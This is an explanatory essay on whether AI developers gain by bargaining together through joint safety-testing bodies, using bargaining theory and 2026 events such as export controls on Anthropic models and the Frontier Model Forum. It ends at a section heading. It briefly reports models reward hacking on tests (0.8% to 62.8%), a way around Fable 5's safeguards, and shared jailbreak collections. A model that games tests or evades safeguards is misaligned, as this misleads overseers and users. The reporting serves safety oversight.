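# Collective bargaining and joint safety-testing bodies among AI developers

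## Who the parties are and what they bargain over

A joint testing body is an organisation through which several AI developers, or several governments, design, run, share or check safety tests of AI models. In collective bargaining, several parties negotiate as a group with a counterparty, as workers do through a union. A testing body's members bargain collectively when they use it to settle terms with an outside party, such as how long a government may examine a new model before release or who pays when a model causes harm. Members may hope to get better terms together than they would separately. It is hard to tell whether they do, because a group can be prominent, well funded and often consulted without changing any terms.

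### Developers, tests and access

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the usual examples, but the category's boundary is unclear. When the Australian government announced plans for compulsory safeguards in November 2026, it described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability" and left the thresholds for later, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The scheme doesn't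 cover models below the threshold, so the threshold is itself worth bargaining over.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that is relevant to safety. Testers check whether a model can break into computer systems by giving it break-in tasks of increasing difficulty and counting how many it completes. To find out whether it tends to deceive, they put it in situations where deception would benefit it and record how often it deceives. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the AI summit at Bletchley Park, governments and developers acknowledged that models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Testing before release is more valuable because the developer can still add safeguards, restrict access to the model or withhold it.

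Pre-release access is permission for an outsider to test a model before the developer makes it available. Until release, the model runs only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders cannot use it without the developer's consent. The law has so far done little to change this. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing laboratory, sees models early under voluntary agreements. The American order also provides for a voluntary framework, and under one of its clauses, it cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or clearance. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without some basis in statute.

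Anthropic used this freedom on 1 September 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without having submitted it to the British institute, although American testers had seen it. ITPro, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute could not simply buy access after the launch, because Anthropic admitted only approved partners. The institute's director wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that none of these partners was outside the United States.

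Later that month, Politico reported, according to ITPro, that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from foreign testers until American officials had examined them. By October the institute was again evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer can refuse access, and its home government can press it to refuse, so a foreign testing body may have to bargain with both.

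Legislators may take away developers' right to refuse testing. Australia's planned rules would oblige frontier companies to allow independent evaluation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up a federal evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. Of these, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None is law, but if one passes, developers will no longer bargain over whether to admit testers, though they will still have much to settle about how the testing works.

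### Four kinds of body

A group's bargaining power depends on what its members have handed over to it. Members of a trade association hand over little. They pay dues, the association does research and speaks for them, and each company remains free to act independently. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic launched in 2023, as CNN reported, is the main example in AI.

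The members of a cooperative own it and buy or sell through it, so it can withhold their product. Ocean Spray, for example, belongs to cranberry growers and markets their crop. An equivalent in AI testing would be a body that decided for all its members whether an outsider got pre-release access to their models.

A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its industry and punishes members who break them, often under government supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) names FINRA as the model for the three companies' reported plan.

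Public testing laboratories, such as the government institutes that formed an international network with no company members in 2024, compare methods and results. They have no models to sell and want to examine those of developers, so developers are the other party in their negotiations.

The four differ most when a member wants to go against the group. An association can do little more than object. A cooperative can enforce its contracts with members, and a self-regulatory organisation can fine or expel them. A government institute answers to its own ministers, regardless of what the network has agreed.

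Bargaining among AI developers is different from bargaining between AI companies and their workers' unions. It is also different from bargaining between AI companies and groups of journalists, researchers and other data producers over the use of their material, which Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue for in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*.

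### The other side of the table

Developers negotiate with governments over rules, access, liability and timing. Timing has been the most contested in the United States. Under the June order, a developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The administration completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

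The framework's voluntary status is disputed. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called it voluntary "in name only", and two episodes in June 2026 support that view to some extent. In the first, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to Amazon's chief executive passing on a company researcher's warning about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the same method affected models that had been on the market for months. It nonetheless disabled both models on 12 June, and the department lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

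In the second episode, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. In each episode the government dealt with one company about that company's own models, so June 2026 is a rough baseline for what a strong developer gets by itself.

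Liability is also unsettled. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Large customers care about price, when a new model arrives and who bears the loss if it goes wrong. Government testing affects the timing. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the 30-day review could delay access to new capabilities. Tam, in *United States*, a guide to the emerging rules on frontier AI, advises business customers to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting duties. A customer might accept one shared set of test results instead of questioning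 every supplier separately, and a group of developers could ask for something in return for providing them. The group could hardly ask for a common price, because competition law treats price agreements between rivals more harshly than almost anything else.

Chip and cloud suppliers sell the computing power on which developers train and test their models. The two sides bargain over price and place in the queue, and a group of developers might also bargain for capacity reserved for testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists shared computing as one way developers could collaborate, partly because it would help smaller companies and partly because safety work loses out when resources are short.

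Developers bargain with insurers over premiums and exclusions. An insurer that covers harm from a model needs to estimate how likely that harm is, and a single company's claims about its own product are a poor basis for the estimate. Comparable test results from several developers would be a better basis, if the tests predict real losses.

Members want developers outside the group to adopt its tests, or at least not to gain customers by skipping them. Outsiders want the tests and a say in any standard that a government may later apply to everyone. They have some reason to be wary. Baker Botts reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer and competition regulator, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

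Companies can have interests on more than one side of a negotiation, so members of a joint body will not always want the same thing from it. Amazon sells cloud computing, develops its own models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its warning triggered the June controls on Anthropic, a fellow member. Nvidia sells chips to other developers and joined five of them in signing a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026.

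### What counts as influence

Bargaining influence is the difference between the terms a party gets and the terms it would get without some feature, such as membership of a group. Suppose a developer would have to give officials 30 days with each new model if it negotiated alone, but only 20 as a member of a group. Membership then saves it ten days. If the developer could have got 20 days alone, membership made no difference on that point, even if the group's name is on the agreement. A group may also win ten days by accepting a heavier audit, so anyone who reports a gain has to say which terms improved, or how they weigh days against audits.

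One can estimate how joining affects a developer's terms by comparing them before and after it joins, or by comparing members with similar non-members that face the same government. Neither method shows what terms the same company would have had at the same moment if it had chosen differently. Both can mislead, because strong companies may be more likely to join and governments change policy for unrelated reasons. Outsiders also have little to compare while the American framework remains unpublished.

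The White House accord shows how easily a group can be given too much credit. Its six signatories agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to review the findings. The text is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies and officials met again on 3 December and set dates, including the end of 2026 for hiring the auditor.

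These terms are light, but joint bargaining by the six companies may not be the reason. According to Baker Botts, the administration had already repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation, so one company might have obtained much the same terms alone. The six signatures also don't show that the companies negotiated as a group.

Visibility and prestige are different from influence, though easier to see. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers joined the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, in about as prestigious a gathering as the field had known. The statement that the UK government issued afterwards set no length of access, no list of tests and no consequence for refusal, so the British institute had nothing in it to invoke when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Lobbying volume is no better as a measure of influence, because it counts the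 meetings, submissions and money a group puts in rather than what they achieve.

A party's disagreement outcome is what it has if no deal is reached. For Mythos 5.1, the British institute's disagreement outcome was no test, and Anthropic's was its launch. A party that can accept its disagreement outcome can hold out for better terms, so parties use threats to make the other side's disagreement outcome worse. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. If developers believe that, they have more to lose by refusing a deal than they did before June.

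Free riding means benefiting from what a group provides without paying a share of its cost. For example, a developer that never joined the Frontier Model Forum could use tests from the public library that the Forum's founders promised. The more freely a group shares its tests, the less reason companies have to join and pay, even though a safety body exists largely to get good tests widely used.

For a small developer, membership will often look like a success because it gets better terms than it could have got alone, though perhaps only because the other members' models are in high demand. It is less clear that the strongest member benefits. It can already get a meeting at the White House and refuse access to a foreign laboratory, and by joining it gives up some freedom to make its own deals. If the group brings it nothing extra, it has good reason to leave, and the group then loses the member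 that counterparties most wanted to deal with. The question is therefore under what conditions the group obtains more than its strongest member could alone.

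## When bargaining together gains more than bargaining alone

A group can improve its members' terms by increasing the total value of a deal or by winning a larger share of the existing value. Bargaining theory deals mostly with the second, and it shows that joining forces can lower the members' share even when they cooperate perfectly.

### How two sides split the gain from a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational parties should expect when both can gain from cooperating. His answer, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

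Suppose a developer and a government can create 100 units of value by agreeing on a testing programme, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's rule picks the split that maximises the product of their gains. If the developer gets x, that product is x × (100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. If the developer could get 20 without a deal by releasing the model untested, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest when x is 60. The developer then keeps its 20 and gets half of the 80 that the deal adds. Nash's rule gives both sides equal gains whenever they can pay each other money and value each extra unit equally.

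Nash showed that only the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains meets four simple conditions. There must be no other deal that both sides would prefer. Two sides in identical positions must gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change the one they choose. The choice must also not depend on the scale each side uses to measure its satisfaction.

*Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, by Chae and Heidhues, describes an easier way to picture the same result, which the economist Frederik Zeuthen had reached in 1930. Each side asks how large a risk of breakdown it would accept to get its own proposal instead of the other's. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 and both get nothing if talks break down. The first demands 70, and the second demands 60, which would leave the first with 40. By holding out, the first party might get 70 instead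 of 40, so it will accept a risk of up to 3 in 7, or about 43%. The second might get 60 instead of 30, so it will accept a risk of up to 50%. The first party is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it has to concede something. Concessions continue until neither side will accept any risk, which happens at 50 each. A better disagreement outcome helps a party because it makes that party less afraid of a breakdown.

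Developers and governments mostly trade in kind, for example access to a model in return for a shorter review. In Nash's own example of such a barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's scales, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Jack kept the toy, the gains would be 8 and 6, which looks fairer, but the product would fall to 48 because Bill values the toy four times as highly as Jack does. Likewise, if a developer would give up a lot to save ten days and officials hardly care about the delay, the developer tends to get its ten days under Nash's rule.

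### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

Now suppose two labs and one government can create a value of 1 only if all three sign. Nash's rule maximises the product of the three parties' gains, so each party gets 1/3 and the labs together get 2/3. If the labs merge into a single bargainer, that bargainer and the government each get 1/2. The labs' combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and each lab's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4. If five labs merged, their combined share would fall from 5/6 to 1/2.

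The game theorist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can lose in this way by bargaining as a group, and economists call this Harsanyi's paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox. The paradox depends on the assumption that a merged pair has the same weight as any single party. After the merger, the government has to satisfy only one party that can block the deal, instead of two.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues accept the result and explain it. They model a group as an institutional player, whose preferences they derive from those of its members. In this model, joining a group is unprofitable in "pure bargaining", where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but it can be profitable where some of the parties could achieve something without the rest.

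*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) gives the formula, which is Nash's product with each member's gain raised to the power of 1 divided by the size of its group. For two merged labs and a government, the solution maximises √a × √b × g, which gives the labs 1/4 each and the government 1/2. Chae and Heidhues derive this partly by requiring that a group of identical members do exactly as well as one delegate bargaining for them all, which more or less assumes the paradox.

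*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) traces the paradox, in which players lose by bargaining as a group, to the number of proposals a group can make. In the usual model, two players who merge have one chance to propose a deal where they previously had two. Vidal-Puga changed the rules so that a group's chance of proposing grows with its size, and tested them on other economists' example of three players, two of whom may join forces against the third. When the pair could achieve nothing extra by themselves, joining under the usual rules lowered each one's payoff slightly, from 1.135 to 1.125. When they kept both chances to propose, joining raised it to 1.167. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) proved that the new rules remove the paradox in every convex game, meaning one in which a player adds more to a group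 the larger the group already is.

In another version of his example, the pair can produce 2.5 together without the third player, compared with 2 separately. Joining then benefits both, even under the usual rules, and raises each one's payoff from 1.219 to 1.25. A group whose members can produce more together without the other side has a better disagreement outcome than they had separately.

*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) accommodates the rival views in a family of solutions where a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant exponent of zero or more. With an exponent of 0, a pair counts as one party and gets 1/2 against a single opponent. With an exponent of 1, it counts as two and gets 2/3, so joining makes no difference. With an exponent of 2, it counts as four and gets 4/5. Theory alone does not determine the exponent, which depends on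 the bargaining procedure, particularly on whether members keep their separate vetoes. A government negotiating with a testing body has to satisfy only that body if the companies have authorised it to sign for them, but if every company must still sign, the government has as many parties to satisfy as before, even though the body sends one negotiator.

### Substitutes and complements

Governments rarely need every lab and can usually get something from a deal with only some of them. Two bargainers are substitutes if the other side needs each one less once it has the other, like two crews that can each run the same machine. They are complements if it needs each one more, like pilots and mechanics. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) studied a firm that has to reach agreement with two groups of workers, who first decide whether to form one union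 or two. They found that the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements.

Chae and Heidhues (2003) explain in *Buyers' Alliances for Bargaining Power* that parties can gain less by bargaining separately because each takes the other's agreement as settled. Each therefore bargains only over the value it adds to that agreement, and gets half of that value.

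Suppose a regulator gains 100 from a deal with two equal labs and would gain 80 from a deal with only one. Each lab then adds only 20 to a deal with the other. If the labs bargain separately, each gets half of that 20, so together they get 20. If they bargain jointly, the regulator stands to lose the whole 100, and the labs together get half of that, or 50, which is 30 more than they get separately.

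Now suppose that one lab alone is worth only 20. Each lab adds 80 to a deal that already includes the other, so each gets 40 by bargaining separately, for a total of 80. A joint deal still gives them 50 between them, so they lose 30 by joining. Two equal labs gain from joining if one alone is worth more than half of the total, which is 50 here, and lose if it is worth less. At exactly half, joining makes no difference. With more than two equal labs, they gain from joining if the last one to sign adds less than the average value per lab.

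Harsanyi's three parties are extreme complements, since one lab is worth nothing without the other. If the total value is 100 and each lab separately splits its added value with the regulator, the labs together get all 100, compared with 67 under Nash's three-way rule. Either way, they get more than the 50 they would get by bargaining as one.

The regulator's interests are the opposite of the labs'. When the labs are substitutes, the regulator keeps 80 by dealing with them separately and 50 by dealing with a joint body. When they are complements, it keeps 20 in separate deals and 50 in a joint one. A government that urges an industry to bargain jointly may just want less paperwork, but it may also have noticed that it keeps less in separate deals. Its support for a joint body therefore doesn't show that the members will get better terms.

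The example greatly simplifies real bargaining by holding the total at 100 however the labs negotiate, splitting every gain equally and making the labs identical. Labs of unequal strength may also disagree about how to divide a joint gain. Still, the example shows what is most useful to know about a proposed group, which is how much the other side would lose if one member stayed out.

### What large buyers have gained in practice

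The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 that large buyers can extract concessions from powerful suppliers and so offset their power. He called this countervailing power. The idea suggests that size itself improves terms, which appeals to people who want to organise the weaker side of a market.

Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, tested it on the prices that American buyers paid for 132 antibiotics between January 1992 and August 1996. They compared what chains of four or more drugstores and owners of three or fewer paid for the same drug, in the same packaging, from the same manufacturer and in the same month. They then compared drugstores with hospitals, which have more freedom to choose between drugs.

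| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with small drugstores | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Under patent | No discount | 8% less |
| Out of patent, original brand | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Out of patent, one generic manufacturer | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Out of patent, several generic manufacturers | No reliable discount | 15% less |

The chains got almost no discount for their size. When Ellison and Snyder allowed for price trends over the period, the largest chain discount was still only 2.3%. Hospitals got much larger discounts because a hospital can keep a formulary, a list of the drugs its doctors may prescribe. It can threaten to leave a drug off the list and buy a rival's. A drugstore has to supply what the customer's doctor prescribed, so a manufacturer with a patent has little reason to lower its price, however many branches the drugstore has.

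It seems unlikely that hospitals paid less simply because they were bigger buyers, although the data did not let Ellison and Snyder compare sizes directly. By the time they wrote, the largest drugstore chain had over 6,200 shops and the largest hospital chain about 170 hospitals. Hospitals also paid 7% to 29% less than drugstores when the comparison included only chain drugstores. If anything, the figures understate the hospitals' advantage, because they leave out secret rebates, which hospitals were more likely to receive.

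Ellison and Snyder cite similar results from other markets. A British inquiry into groceries found that large retailers got discounts on store-brand goods, where they could switch suppliers, but not on suppliers' own brands. In a study of hospital services in Connecticut, an insurer's size mattered less than its ability to send patients to cheaper hospitals. Countervailing power seems to come mainly from being able to switch suppliers. Governments that pool their drug purchases lack much of this power if they cannot agree on which drugs to refuse.

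The zero result for patented drugs also fits the theory of added value. If a manufacturer earns the same profit from one drugstore's orders whatever other drugstores buy, the drugstores are neither substitutes nor complements for the manufacturer, and bargaining together should not change their terms.

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, looked for substitutes and complements more directly in American cable television, where channel owners sell their channels to local cable operators and also earn money from advertising. If each additional operator brings a channel less advertising revenue than the one before, the surplus function is concave, the operators are substitutes, and a merger improves their bargaining position. If each brings more, the function is convex, the operators are complements, and a merger worsens their position. Using several years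 of advertising revenue, Chipty and Snyder estimated that the function was convex, so merging would have weakened the operators' bargaining position, contrary to what Galbraith's idea suggests.

*Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016), a later study of the same industry, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast negotiate fees about 25% lower than smaller ones do. This seems to conflict with Chipty and Snyder's finding, but the two may be compatible. Chipty and Snyder assumed that the parties split each gain equally whatever their size, so they estimated only how a merger changes the total gain. A large distributor may also get more than half of it. However, unlike Comcast, which is a single company, a group of rivals would have to stop its members from making separate deals.

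Attitudes to risk are one reason why a larger group might negotiate a better split. Chae and Heidhues studied alliances of buyers in entirely separate markets. For example, a buyer's satisfaction might grow with the square root of its money, so that losing everything is much worse for it than losing half. If it bargains over 100 with a seller who is indifferent to risk, Nash's rule gives it about 33. If it is already sure of 33 from another deal, it gets about 45 from this seller, because it would no longer be left with nothing if the talks failed. Members of an alliance can gain in this way from having several negotiations, and they can also share the loss if one breaks down. Chae and Heidhues prove that both effects arise under a common family of assumptions about risk aversion, though risk aversion alone does not guarantee either.

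They suggest this helps explain why small firms so often buy through cooperatives, such as Edeka in Germany, which has about 5,000 mostly small retailers as members. A young AI company whose survival depends on one release would have the same reason to join a group. Google would gain little, because it can survive a delayed model.

### When AI developers are substitutes

Whether labs are substitutes depends on what the other side wants from them. A government that wants to know how good the best models are at breaking into computers can learn most of this by examining one or two labs, if the leading labs are about equally advanced. A ministry that wants a model for its own staff may need only one lab. In both cases a second lab adds less than the first, so the labs would get better terms by bargaining together.

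When a government wants to prevent a disaster, however, the labs are complements. Suppose that three labs have models that could help an attacker shut down a power grid. If only two accept testing and safeguards, the attacker can use the third lab's model, so most of the protection arrives only when the last lab signs. By Horn and Wolinsky's reasoning, each lab should then bargain for itself. A joint testing body may well get its members worse terms on disaster prevention, which is much of its purpose, than they could get separately.

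Whether suppliers are substitutes or complements also depends on the customer. A retailer that wants a model to answer customers' questions can choose between suppliers, so they are substitutes. A law firm that uses one supplier's model to check the work of another supplier's model needs both, so those suppliers are complements. Test results can be complements even when the models are substitutes, because a buyer or an insurer learns little from one supplier's score without others to compare it with.

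One government can be in both positions at once. During the June export controls on Anthropic, officials and companies could still use models from OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic was partly replaceable as a supplier. That presumably made the controls easier for the government to impose. But if officials were right that there was a dangerous way around Anthropic's safeguards, a rival's safer model did not remove the danger. Developers seeking better terms would therefore bargain jointly over supply and separately over safety commitments if they could keep the two apart, but governments have strong reason to link them.

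### The threat to refuse together

In the example with substitutes, the labs get 50 from a joint deal only because the regulator would get nothing if they both refused. The regulator has to believe that they would refuse, but each lab has a reason to make a separate deal. If the labs share their 50 equally, each gets 25. If one lab makes a separate deal while the regulator expects the other to keep refusing, that deal is worth 80 and the lab gets half, or 40. If both make separate deals, each gets 10.

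With complements, labs have no such temptation, because a lab that defected would make a deal worth only 20 and get 10, less than its 25 from the joint deal. For two equal labs, joining and defecting both become worthwhile when one lab alone is worth more than half of the total. A group is therefore hardest to hold together when it can improve its members' terms.

The form of the body therefore matters. A cooperative that controlled access to all its members' models could enforce a joint refusal, although competition law may forbid such a pact between rivals. It is also hard to predict how members would divide their gains if some of them could leave together. Ray and Vohra (2025) observe that economists still have no widely applicable account of such cases.

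An experiment by Lu and Stancsics gives some support to the emphasis on credibility. Three people bargained freely over chat, and bargaining power raised payoffs only where excluding one of the smaller players was a credible threat. A laboratory experiment with three people differs greatly from a White House negotiation, but empty threats are unlikely to be more persuasive when billions of dollars are at stake.

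Even developers who bargain as a group can harm themselves by refusing a deal with their home government, because the government can restrict exports and legislators can make testing compulsory. Nash's 1950 bargaining solution applies where neither side can hurt the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends it to disputes like this one, in which threats play a part.

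Suppose a joint refusal would lead Congress to pass a compulsory regime that is worth 60 to the government and costs the labs 20. Without a deal, the two sides would have 40 between them, so a deal worth 100 adds 60. Each side gets half of that gain on top of its disagreement outcome, which leaves the government with 90 and the labs with 10 together. If the labs had bargained separately and Congress had left them alone, they would have had 20 together. Organising has made them worse off, although no member broke ranks and the government never had to carry out its threat.

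This is a real danger in the United States, where bills for such a regime are already before Congress. A coordinated refusal to submit models for testing would give the bills' supporters their best argument. It would also damage the testing body, because companies pay for it to show customers that their models are safe, and they would be threatening to release models that no outsider had checked.

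A developer loses less by refusing a foreign government than its own, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute without needing a group. A joint refusal would have left the institute worse off, because it would also have lost access to the other companies' new models. But if the strongest developer can already refuse alone, it is unclear what it would gain from others joining it, unless the institute is willing to hold out only because it has access to rivals' models.

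The drug evidence suggests that joint bargaining works better with counterparties that the group could more easily do without. Much as a hospital keeps a formulary, a testing body could keep a list of outside auditors or cloud suppliers that its members would use, and drop any that offered poor terms. The companies that signed the White House accord, for example, need outside auditors, but auditors compete for work, so the companies could carry out a threat to switch auditors with little harm to themselves. They could not replace the American government in the same way.

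A group can also gain without threats if it makes the deal itself more valuable. In the example, labs that are complements get 80 from separate deals and half the value of a joint deal, so the joint deal would have to be worth 160, not 100, for them to do as well together. If the labs are substitutes, any joint deal worth more than 40 already leaves them better off.

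## What shared testing gives a group to bargain with

Developers can make a joint deal more valuable by including shared safety tests. A group could also threaten to withdraw the tests, but the threat works only if the other side values them and could not easily replace them.

### What the other side would lose

The most obvious benefit of sharing tests is lower cost. Suppose a thorough test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon costs $6 million to develop. Six developers would spend $36 million in total if each developed its own, but only $1 million each if they shared one. This saving is a good reason to join a group, but it doesn't give the group leverage over a government. If members would run the test anyway, they save $5 million each with or without a deal, so the saving doesn't affect how the group and the government split the deal's value. If the group stopped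 sharing, the government would lose only the tests that members then stopped running, and those would probably be at the smaller companies.

The cost of testing matters more when a deal requires a test that developers would otherwise skip. If a deal between a government and a developer is worth 100 and the test costs the developer 20, they have 80 to divide, and Nash's rule gives each of them 40. If sharing the test with other developers cuts the cost to 4, each side gets 48. A threat to stop sharing is weak because the developer would lose 8, just as the government would.

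Insurers and other outsiders care about comparable results. Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Two developers that both report a 5% failure rate may have used different questions and graders. If the group withdrew a common test, an insurer would have to pay for its own test or charge every developer more to cover the uncertainty.

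The insurer would lose little if the test predicted little about real accidents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting (WFAE, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can also compare it with others without the developers' help. Gray Swan, a startup, publishes a tracker that covers 17 indicators of risk and pays for the public assessments itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. One indicator is reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a test to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A buyer with these results would have little need for a similar comparison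 from the developers, so a developers' group has a clearer advantage before release.

A testing body could also award a seal to models that pass. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, does something similar with AILuminate, which grades AI systems on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. If customers insist on a seal, the body gains power, mainly over developers, who lose sales if they fail to get one. If the body stopped awarding seals, customers would lose a convenient signal, but a government would lose very little unless its own rules relied on the seal.

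Private knowledge of incidents would be harder to replace. Developers can see how people try to misuse their models, and an attack that works on one company's model may well work on another's. Companies that pool their reports can spot patterns that no single company would see. A government that lost those reports would lose early warnings, because it has no equivalent records of its own.

However, a group could hardly threaten to withhold such warnings. A company that kept quiet about a biological weapons risk to get a shorter review would face public outrage, and legislators could make reporting compulsory. For the threat to work, the group would also have to stop its members from talking to officials directly, and many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, as the Frontier Model Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole (2026),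 in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

A group can also save a regulator work by giving it a single expert view. An agency that wants to write rules on testing has to find out which tests are good. It can hire specialists, or it can ask each company and try to reconcile the answers. If a group has already reconciled them, the agency needs less staff or time. The agency might still prefer to do the work itself, since the companies it consults will be subject to the rules.

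The Frontier Model Forum has produced plenty of this kind of advice. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five technical reports, and had sent the US government five formal comments, according to its *Publications*. But it has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. He did express a mild policy preference, asking policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information before creating new ones. A body that keeps to such a policy can inform officials, but it can't easily make its advice conditional on better terms.

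### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members two years later. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety and intend to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Because of the safety requirement, membership is weak evidence of a good safety record. Each company has one person on the board, usually a policy executive.

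The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025. Its six members therefore paid at most $500,000 each on average in 2025. The AI Safety Fund, which the founders set up with philanthropic partners, is larger, at $12 million. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 more in November 2025.

One test the fund supported is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions, some with photographs or microscope images, measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. SecureBio offers the test to companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so a government can use it without a deal with the Forum.

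In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They may report weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only members receive the information.

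The agreement is voluntary, so members can withhold weaknesses they have found, incidents, their own test results and the abilities of unreleased models. They have still exchanged some information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*. The Forum credited these exchanges with helping members make their models safer, but it gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how much members held back. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the group.

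The rules also limit how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, better evaluations and safety research, but not bargaining with a government. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. It therefore has good reason to want officials to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports, but this separation also keeps the group's most valuable information from the officials it might influence.

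Members cooperate more easily when they face the same commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their models' outputs without permission. All three want to stop the copying, and they can work on it together without any of them having to admit that its model is less safe than the others'.

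The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was very different. It concerned a way around the model's safeguards, which the sharing agreement covers, and both Amazon and Anthropic had signed that agreement. Amazon may have also used the Forum's channel, but its chief executive took the warning to officials. A group cannot bargain with private knowledge if any member can give it to the government.

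### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

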